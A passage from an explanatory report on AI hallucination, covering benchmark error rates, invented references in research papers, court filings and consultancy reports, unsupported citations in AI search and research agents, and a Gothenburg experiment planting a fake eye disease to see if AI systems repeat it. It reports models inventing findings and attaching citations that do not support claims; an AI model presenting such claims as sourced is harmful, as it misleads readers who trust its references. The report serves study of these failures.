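| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
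| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped a lot on research and medicine. In two cases, GPT-5.2 on law and Opus on programming, the error rate was slightly higher with search. But each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 coding answers, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

Search was better at fixing references than at fixing what the models wrote about them. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's false references from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, but the share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Opus's share of unsupported claims fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues found that Opus cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open. Part of Opus's lead may therefore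 come from citing sources that are easier to read, which are not always the best ones for a research question.

These rates are higher than the share of claims that are false, because an unsupported claim may still be true. They are probably lower than the share of answers that contain a problem. If 30% of claims are unsupported and failures are independent, an answer with five claims has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Failures probably cluster in bad answers, so the real figure should be lower, but most answers of that length would still contain at least one. The averages in the bottom row are harder to interpret because they combine rates per claim in three subjects with a rate per answer in programming.

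The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research, and the judge agreed with them on 97% of the references but only 87.9% of the decisions about support. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of those decisions, so some of the disagreement reflects cases that are hard for people too. Small differences between models' scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

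Hallucinations became more common later in a conversation, except in programming. A model reads the whole conversation before each reply, including its own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in first answers reappeared in later ones. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the conversations moved from broad requests, such as building a whole program, to narrow ones, such as fixing one function.

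### The same question asked again

Most tests put each question to a model once, but for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

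Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims that surround the more sensitive questions. Some answers gave outdated information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. In a few cases the answers were inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

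Errors of date and place are hard to express as a rate, because the same sentence about a benefit may be true for a reader in England and false for one in Scotland, or true in March and false in April. A test with one fixed answer for each question has to leave such questions out or specify the date and place. AA-Omniscience's question writer adds details such as version numbers until only one answer is correct, but people rarely ask questions that way. Full Fact's 22 questions are too few for a general error rate, but they show a kind of mistake that the larger tests mostly exclude by design.

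*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently AI models get easy tasks right. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 136 tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. Each task has four versions that differ in details like names, order or layout, making 544 questions in total. They put every question to each of 18 models six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, on four out of four tries at the same question, and on all sixteen tries at a task, four at each version.

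The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and averaged 86% on the sixteen-try measure. The last column below shows what the sixteen-try figure would be if every question were equally hard and every try were independent.

| Model (2026) | One try | Four out of four | Sixteen out of sixteen | Sixteen independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
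| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | less than 1% |

Scores fall from one try to sixteen partly because more tries give a model more chances to make an error. The last two columns show that all four models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which was wrong on 2.2% of single tries. Almost all of those errors were on questions it got wrong every time, so asking it again would almost never have exposed the mistake. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the sixteen-try measure came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

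Small changes in a question also mattered. When one of the twelve best models made errors on a task, it usually made them on only one of the four versions and solved the other three on every try. Models from different companies often failed the same version. In one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, though most had no trouble with the other three. A person who sees a chatbot solve one version would naturally expect it to solve the next.

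A test score can stay stable even when individual answers change, as long as the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the net scores hardly moved, but this doesn't show that the individual answers stayed the same.

Humanity's First Exam overstates how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Many of its tasks also depend on images, and misreading an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On tasks that used only text, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the sixteen-try measure. Volunteers working without tools got 90.8% of the original versions right, a lower score than the best models got on a single try, although nobody measured how consistent the volunteers were.

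### From a rate to a single answer

An error rate is most useful to someone who handles many answers. If a company sends its customers 10,000 AI answers a month and 2% are wrong, it should expect about 200 wrong answers and can set aside money and staff to deal with them. Someone with a single answer needs to know the chance that that answer is wrong, which may be far from the average error rate.

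Suppose that nine in ten of the questions people ask are easy and a model gets 99% of them right, but it gets only 60% of the hard ones right. Its published overall error rate would be 4.9%. The risk of a wrong answer would be 1% for an easy question and 40% for a hard one, which is about eight times the published rate. Hard questions would produce about four-fifths of the wrong answers.

The tests suggest that questions are harder for AI models when they involve rules that have changed recently or differ from place to place, details that appear only in the full text of a document, or real but obscure subjects. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and research papers than about real but little-known ones. This fits the idea that a partly familiar name prompts a model to guess.

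Anyone who already has an answer can also ignore the questions the model declined. On AA-Omniscience, Fable got 12% of all questions wrong but gave a clearly right or wrong answer to only 91%, so about 13% of those answers (12/91) were wrong. That 13% is a better starting point than the 12% or the 57% for judging a single answer to a similar question, given without search.

The wording of an answer may not help much in judging whether it is wrong. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to sort wrong answers, and most of those it examined carried no warning. It found some expression of doubt, or an alternative answer, in 39% of the cases from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. Nobody labelled the right answers in the same way, so it's unclear from these figures whether doubt is a sign of error.

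## References to sources that do not exist

A reference lets a reader check a claim without trusting whoever made it. An invented reference cites a work, court case or web page that does not exist, so it makes an answer look better supported while giving the reader nothing to check. Invented references are among the easiest hallucinations to count, because a cited source either exists or doesn't. They therefore give unusually good evidence of how many false statements get past people who use AI.

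### How a model composes a reference

A language model writing from memory composes a reference like any other text, adding one piece at a time, each likely given the pieces before it. Nothing in this process checks that the finished reference matches a real work. If someone asks for a paper on sleep and depression, the model may begin with the surname of a researcher who has published a lot on the subject, then add a recent year, a title made of words that often appear together in such titles, and a journal that prints such papers. Many references end with a DOI, an identifier that publishers assign to each article. The first digits indicate the publisher, so a model can learn them, but the rest is often arbitrary.

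If a reference appeared many times in the training text, the most likely continuation is usually the real one. Models should therefore invent more references on subjects with a smaller literature, and Linardon, Jarman and colleagues found this pattern in a study published in November 2025. They had GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, write six literature reviews about three mental disorders. Of its 176 references, 35 (20%) did not exist. The share was 6% for depression, which has a very large literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Nearly half of the real references contained an error, most often a wrong DOI.

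An invented reference can also contain pieces of a real one. Nature (2026) describes a citation that credited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac with a paper in the journal *Nature*. The paper's title resembled that of a 2021 preprint (a paper posted online without peer review) that he had never formally published, and the citation's DOI did not lead to that preprint.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and checked 69,557 references. When at least three models gave the same reference, the share of real references rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. This makes sense if models remember the same real works but make up different ones to fill gaps. The models gave no formal references in 3,030 replies unless the researchers had asked for them. That fits the idea that post-trained models invent references partly because they have learned to follow instructions.

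An invented reference has correct spelling, consistent punctuation and a suitable journal, so it looks as if somebody took care over it, even though the work does not exist. When a careless person misspells a name or copies the wrong page number, the reference looks untidy, but a reader can usually still find the work.

A reference can become false even when the person who chose it had a real source. In 2025 an expert witness's declaration for Anthropic, which was defending a lawsuit, cited an article that did not exist as described. According to MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem*, the error arose when someone used Claude to format the references. The real article was eventually found.

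### An audit of 111 million references

Tests of models can't show how many invented references end up in papers, because authors may remove them first. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references in about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles.

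Zhao and colleagues first compared the title of each reference with two large catalogues of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They allowed for small differences, such as up to three changed characters or a missing subtitle, and matched 95.1% of references. An AI model then removed references to non-academic sources, such as news articles and government reports, and extracted titles again where the software had misread them. The researchers looked up the remaining 1.54% in Google Scholar. According to their supplement, they accepted a work as real if Google Scholar had a record of the paper itself or at least three mentions of it elsewhere.

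Some real works still failed every step because they were obscure or the software had garbled their titles, so the researchers did not count every unmatched reference as invented. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they treated that earlier rate as ordinary error and counted only the rise above it. For example, if 3 references in 1,000 were unmatched before ChatGPT and 7 in 1,000 are now, they would estimate that 4 in 1,000 are invented, and about four in seven of the unmatched references should not exist. To test this, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive, and the results were broadly consistent with the predictions.

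| Archive | Contents | Papers examined | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in mathematics, physics and computing | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science and law | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Journal articles in medicine and biology | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

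Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references across the four archives for 2025. The figure is less precise than it looks, because their data end in August and they projected the other four months from a curve of exponential growth. Even at August's rate, those months would account for about 51,000 of the total. The researchers presumably also scaled up the PubMed Central count to cover the whole archive, since they examined only a tenth of its recent papers, and 0.27% of the references in that sample comes to fewer than 1,000 a month.

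They reasonably call the estimate conservative, because they left out references without a title and did not count real titles with the wrong authors or journal. It is less clear that AI caused the whole rise. The researchers adjusted for changes in which journals and conferences people cited, and found more invented references in papers whose abstracts detection software flagged as AI-written. Across arXiv subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and invented references was 0.44. That is moderate, and AI detectors make mistakes, but no other explanation fits the timing as well.

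The rise was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which can produce whole lists of references, may explain the delay. The HalluHard results suggest that these tools should invent fewer references than a model working from memory. But the number invented can still grow if people ask the tools for many more references.

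### Which papers contained them

Most affected papers in the audit had a mainly sound reference list with one or a few bad entries, which is harder to spot than a list of obvious fabrications. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the invented references therefore did not come from a few authors publishing papers full of them.

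Rates were highest in social science and computer science, and higher in papers by one author or a small team. In papers with unmatched references, the last-named author, who in many fields is the senior researcher, had published less before 2023 than the last author on similar papers without them. The gap was 62% on arXiv and 73% on SSRN, but only 27% in PubMed Central. Inexperienced researchers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a paper doesn't exist. By 2025 these last authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group, so their mistakes affected more papers.

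When the authors named in invented references could be matched to real people, those people tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references. A model is likely to begin a reference with a famous name, which also makes the reference more convincing.

An estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who decide whether a submission is suitable for the archive but don't check its references systematically. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in rejected submissions as in accepted ones, probably because the rejected papers had other faults too.

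Peer review also missed most of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The most influential tenth of journals had noticeably lower rates than the least influential tenth, but there was no clear trend in between. A reader therefore can't assume that a reference exists just because the paper appeared in a fairly good journal.

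### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to persuade a judge, and their opponents have a motive to check them. Since April 2025, the French researcher Damien Charlotin has kept a public list of court decisions involving hallucinated material. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that an entry normally requires a court to have found or implied that a party relied on such material, though he includes some cases where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. According to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, the list grew from 1,455 cases in mid-May to 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

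The pace of new cases may be slowing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 a little over halfway through the fourth quarter, and he may yet find more from earlier months. He mainly credits better AI models for the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases overall.

The list can't show how common invented cases are, because nobody knows how many go unnoticed. Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, searched millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations. About 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before chatbots. AI may still have invented more than a few, because a rise of 0.39 percentage points, as seen in unmatched references on arXiv, would be hard to distinguish from small yearly changes in a 6% error rate. Sobel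 and colleagues stress that it is hard to tell a hallucination from a human mistake at this scale.

In a recent English case, invented citations passed through several professionals unnoticed. Andreea-Maria Tobosaru and Ionut-Andrei Tofan were appealing against extradition to Romania, opposed by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. The CPS's written grounds cited two decisions that did not exist. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that a junior barrister on the CPS side repeated both citations in another document. The citations were already before the court when it considered whether to let the appeals proceed, but nobody noticed that they were false.

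The junior barrister later tried to find the two decisions, couldn't, and told the CPS. Shortly afterwards, the appellants' lawyers independently found the same problem. The CPS apologised to the court, but its letter credited only the appellants' lawyers with the discovery. According to Law Gazette, the CPS then had to apologise again for that inaccuracy. The court heard the appeals in February 2026 and dismissed them in July. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS accepted that AI may have produced the citations, but told the judge that "the operative cause was human error".

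In April 2026, two months after that hearing, a CPS prosecutor relied on another non-existent judgment when deciding to continue prosecuting a child. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) gives the citation as *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, which has the standard form for a judgment of the Court of Appeal's criminal division. The citation appeared three times in the written record of the prosecutor's decision, and a chief prosecutor confirmed that decision six days later. The child's lawyers discovered the error only after the CPS disclosed the record in October. The *Guardian* reported that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search, much like the match that West Midlands Police cited. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not changed the outcome.

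### What courts do about it

Most of the American cases on Charlotin's list involve invented citations by people who are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed all 1,492 of these cases in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885, and lawyers were involved in 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases, about a fifth, included a professional sanction such as a suspension, and 158 included a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, but these sums combine fines with the other side's legal costs, so they overstate the fines.

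How a lawyer responds when false citations are discovered can matter as much as the original mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for the decisions, they supplied copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. In a 2026 case that ended in a $2,500 penalty, a federal appeals court said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

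Penalties don't always deter people, even those who have already been warned. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite invented cases again, then cited another in the next sentence.

### Reports from professional firms

Invented references have also appeared in the work of large firms, which have reviewers, training and reputations to protect. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte that credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor in Sydney, with a book that does not exist. Fortune (2025) reports that Rudge, a researcher who read the report, became suspicious because the book's title was outside Crawford's field and he had never heard of it. Deloitte corrected the report in September and agreed to refund part of its fee. It said the changes did not affect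 the findings or recommendations.

That defence is plausible only if the references played no part in the findings. It is harder to apply to a separate Deloitte report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. According to Fortune (2025), that report drew on made-up papers for its conclusions about cost-effectiveness and credited real researchers with papers they had not worked on. Replacing the reference is not enough if the conclusion came from a study that doesn't exist.

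KPMG, another large consultancy, published a report about AI agents in October 2025. The AI-detection company GPTZero later checked the report's 45 citations and found that only five pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. GPTZero called the other 40 titles fake, but it has a commercial interest in such findings, and some of the 40 seem to be loose paraphrases of real sources. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed what the report said about their use of AI. The *Financial Times* confirmed the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, and KPMG withdrew the report.

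In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York judge for a motion that contained invented citations. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that the firm's opponents had found the fake citations. The firm already had policies and training on the use of AI.

In all these cases, people outside the firm exposed the errors, often because they knew the subject or had a reason to check. Internal reviewers may miss an invented reference if they read only for argument and style. Opposing lawyers can miss one too. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the judges asked a lawyer for the city why she had not reported fabrications in the other side's brief. She replied that she had focused only on the part that concerned the city.

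### How an invented reference spreads

Authors often copy references from earlier papers without reading the works themselves. Invented references can also spread this way, and each copy makes them look more real. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so someone who searches for an invented title may find an entry and conclude that the work exists. Among references to nonexistent works, Zhao and colleagues found that the share already listed in Google Scholar has risen steeply since 2024.

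This also weakens the audit's method. The researchers accepted a work as real if Google Scholar showed at least three mentions of it, since one or two might come from the paper that invented it. Invented references therefore pass as real once three papers have copied them, and more will pass as they spread.

AI systems can also repeat invented references. A search assistant may pass on false claims from a consultancy's report with a link to the respected firm that published it, which GPTZero's chief executive calls "secondary hallucinations". Developers also train models on many of the open-access papers in the audit. If an invented reference appears often enough in those papers, a model could learn it as well as it learns a real one. Several models might then give the same false reference, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence that a work exists. Zhao and colleagues warn of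 this feedback loop but did not measure it.

### What courts, journals and conferences require

Most institutions make the person who submits a document responsible for its references, whatever tool produced them. In June 2025 the High Court dealt with two English lawyers who had cited fictitious cases (*Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey*, 2025). It decided against contempt proceedings but warned that future hearings would also examine the conduct of those in charge. According to New Law Journal (2025), they must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties. Courts can order a lawyer to pay costs, strike out a case or refer the lawyer to a regulator.

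American courts differ on whether to require a specific certification in filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new state rule requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered but rejected a certification rule for AI use. Another federal appeals court punished one firm in part by imposing a two-year certification requirement.

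Sobel and colleagues argue that courts should treat a bad citation the same way whether a person or an AI system produced it. This is practical because a court can establish that a case doesn't exist far more easily than it can find out which software a lawyer used. In 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, Charlotin's list records the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". But AI lets people produce false citations much faster, so a duty that worked for occasional typing errors may need more enforcement now.

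Academic rules also rely mainly on authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, holds authors responsible for AI-generated material and advises them to check references against a database or the original work. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose substantial AI use in 2026 submissions and held them responsible for the resulting text. GPTZero still reported more than 50 hallucinations in papers submitted to the conference. These rules do little if neither editors nor reviewers check that the cited works exist.

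Checking whether a cited source exists is becoming easy enough to do routinely. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that compares legal citations with more than 18 million in its database. The tool can flag a case it can't find, but someone still has to read a real case to see whether it supports the claim.

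## Real sources that do not support the answer

An unsupported citation links to a real source that does not support the answer's claim. The HalluHard results showed that web search is less effective at preventing unsupported citations than invented references. Unsupported citations are also harder to notice, because the link opens and the page is usually about the right subject.

### From the question to the link

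An AI search system produces an answer in stages, and each stage can go wrong. It turns the question into one or more search queries, retrieves pages that match them, and selects pages or passages for the language model to read. The model then writes a summary. In some systems, the model adds links as it writes, while others finish the text first and then look for pages to cite.

A slanted question can lead to a one-sided answer. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search and research tools with 168 debate questions, including "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The research tools gave only one side in 55% to 95% of their answers, depending on the tool. An answer can be one-sided even if every sentence in it has a good source.

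Many examples of the later failures come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. An assistant can retrieve an outdated page, as when Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. It can also select an unsuitable source. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity based part of its answer on a satirical column and presented the jokes as fact.

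The model can also misrepresent a reliable source. Gemini wrote that Donald Trump had put tariffs on "fentanyl-related items" from Canada and Mexico, but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

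A summary may contain a finding that its source never reported. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarise a paper that Illingworth and Kirsten Jack had written in 2018. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper actually analyses poems about environmental change from workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It doesn't measure memory, and the 27% figure doesn't appear in it. Someone who looked it up would have found a real journal article about poetry, and might not have checked whether it contained the finding.

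Illingworth finds that newer models make fewer such errors but still overclaim, for example by reporting a correlation as a cause. The post cites a 2025 comparison of summaries of 100 medical articles, in which three models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as experts' to contain broad generalisations.

Finally, a model can attach an unrelated link to a claim that comes from its training. In May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was the current pope. It added, correctly, that he was elected in 2013 and was the first pope from Latin America, but it linked these facts to Wikipedia's article about Yle. The model had probably learned them in training. Yle's journalists called such references "ceremonial citations".

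### Two measures of support

Researchers commonly grade links with two measures. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines citation recall as the share of claims supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of links that support the claim they are attached to. For example, someone might ask about a town's swimming pool and get an answer with four claims and four links.

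| Claim | Linked page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The pool opened in 1934 | Town history | Yes |
| It closed in 2019 because of a leaking roof | Local newspaper | Yes |
| (same claim) | Council minutes | Yes |
| Repairs cost £2.1 million | Local newspaper | No, it says £1.2 million |
| It reopened in May 2024 | None | No link |

Two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four links support their claims, so precision is 75%. If the developer deleted the link for the repair cost, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%, although the wrong figure would still be in the answer.

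The scores also depend on the grader's rules. If the newspaper gave only the date of the closure and the minutes gave only the reason, a grader who read the two pages together would still count the claim as supported, but one who judged each page separately would not, and both measures would fall to 25%.

Suppose instead that the newspaper also reported the reopening. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues count a statement as unsupported only if none of the answer's listed sources supports it, so they would count three of the four claims as supported, including the last one, which has no link.

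Neither measure tests whether a claim is true. The first claim still counts as supported if the town history has the wrong year, and the reopening date may be right even though it has no link.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google places summaries called AI Overviews above its search results and says more than two billion people see them. The company also says they generally don't hallucinate the way other AI systems might, because the model works from retrieved pages.

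Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested that assurance in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States and got 7,583 Overviews. An AI model split these into single claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages the Overview cited.

| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
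| Supported less directly | 4.4% | The Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for the previous year) |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page says 2023) |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the source says it loops around without entering orbit) |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

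The last three rows add up to 11.0% before rounding, or about one claim in nine. Overviews averaged 13 claims, and 58% had at least one unsupported claim.

Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages its Overview cited, typically eight, not just the page linked beside it. A claim could therefore pass even if its own link led to the wrong page. The 11% measures how well the sources as a whole support the text, and a reader who clicks only the link beside a claim may find support less often.

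The true rate could be much lower than 11%. The researchers did not read pages on social media and video sites, which many Overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather and school-closure pages also change by the hour, so a forecast that was accurate when Google showed it could look unsupported by the time the researchers saved the page.

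The total could also be higher. Two people checked 100 of the AI model's verdicts and agreed with all 60 in which it found a problem. But they checked only 20 of the 82,933 claims it marked as clearly supported. A sample of 20 could easily miss an error rate of a few percent, which would add a few percentage points to the total.

The credibility of the sources cited in the Overviews had little to do with whether they supported the claims, so citing more credible sources would not necessarily help. On average, the Overviews cited more credible sites than the full first page of search results, but not more credible than the top three results.

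Health claims were the best supported of any topic, at 94.8%, but only 74 Overviews were about health, while more than a third were about sport. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers only medical Overviews. Its researchers could score just 12,175 of 24,060 statements, because the rest had no link or linked to pages the researchers could not fully recover. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

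### News answers

For a study by the EBU and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a significant sourcing problem in 31%, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

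Gemini accounts for much of the overall sourcing figure, which would be about 18% without it. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Many of Gemini's failures were missing links rather than sources that didn't support the answer, since 42% of its answers gave no direct link.

The wording of the questions may have made this worse. Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few people include when they ask for news. In response, Gemini often wrote "according to" the broadcaster without linking to it. For example, it attributed an account of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links went to CBC's site.

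These figures describe AI assistants from mid-2025, which were already improving. Among answers that BBC journalists graded, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The graders also had a stake in the outcome, because their employers want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI. But they knew the subjects and often the cited articles, so they could catch distortions that an automated judge might miss.

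The 31% can't be compared with the 11% for AI Overviews because one is a share of answers and the other is a share of claims.

### Research reports

Research tools search the web many times and write long reports with dozens of links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. The researchers, who work at the consultancy PwC, checked whether each link worked. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The researchers had adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. The table shows five of the models, some of which have since been replaced by newer versions.

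| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The grading was strict. A link at the end of a passage counted as the citation for every earlier sentence without its own link, even if it belonged only to the last sentence. A link failed if the judge was uncertain. Other tests give different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which 78% to 94% of citations were accurate and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The gap between links that work and links that support their claims is more informative than the exact percentages.

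More searching made the reports less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's links that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were on topic, so the researchers think the models mix up which information came from which source as the number of sources grows.

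Hirsch and colleagues used 20 research tasks to trace where such errors arise in three open-source research tools. In each tool, several AI agents pass notes to one another, and a lead agent assembles the report. Agents that summarised a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the cases sampled. In AI-Q, a tool from the chipmaker Nvidia, an agent that merged all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62% of the cases sampled.

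AI-Q's reports had a citation recall of 59%, and the lead agent introduced 85% of the errors. About 70% of the lead agent's errors were citation mistakes rather than hallucinations. In those cases, the agent's notes contained a basis for the claim, but it left out a link, gave an incomplete set of links, or relied on a note that had no source. A reader who follows the links in such a report may wrongly conclude that the claim was made up.

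The opposite happened with TrajectoryKit, a tool that ran on a much smaller model. Its recall was 7%, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. It repeatedly invented a precise statistic and cited a real source that did not contain it, much like the 27% figure in the summary of Illingworth's paper.

These results are approximate because the automated judge's verdicts matched people's on only 76% of 50 sentences. Telling AI-Q's lead agent not to use uncited information raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6% in a larger set of 50 tasks. The gain is not much larger than the margin of error on either figure.

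### A source that is itself false

A linked page can fully support a claim and still mislead readers if the page itself is wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of Gothenburg, led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether AI systems would repeat it. The supposed symptoms were sore eyes and darkened skin around them, caused by blue light from screens. The team published a blog post and then put two fake papers on a preprint server.

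The papers contained plenty of warnings for anyone who read them. Doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eye complaints. The lead author was listed at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The acknowledgements included thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and the listed funders included the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*.

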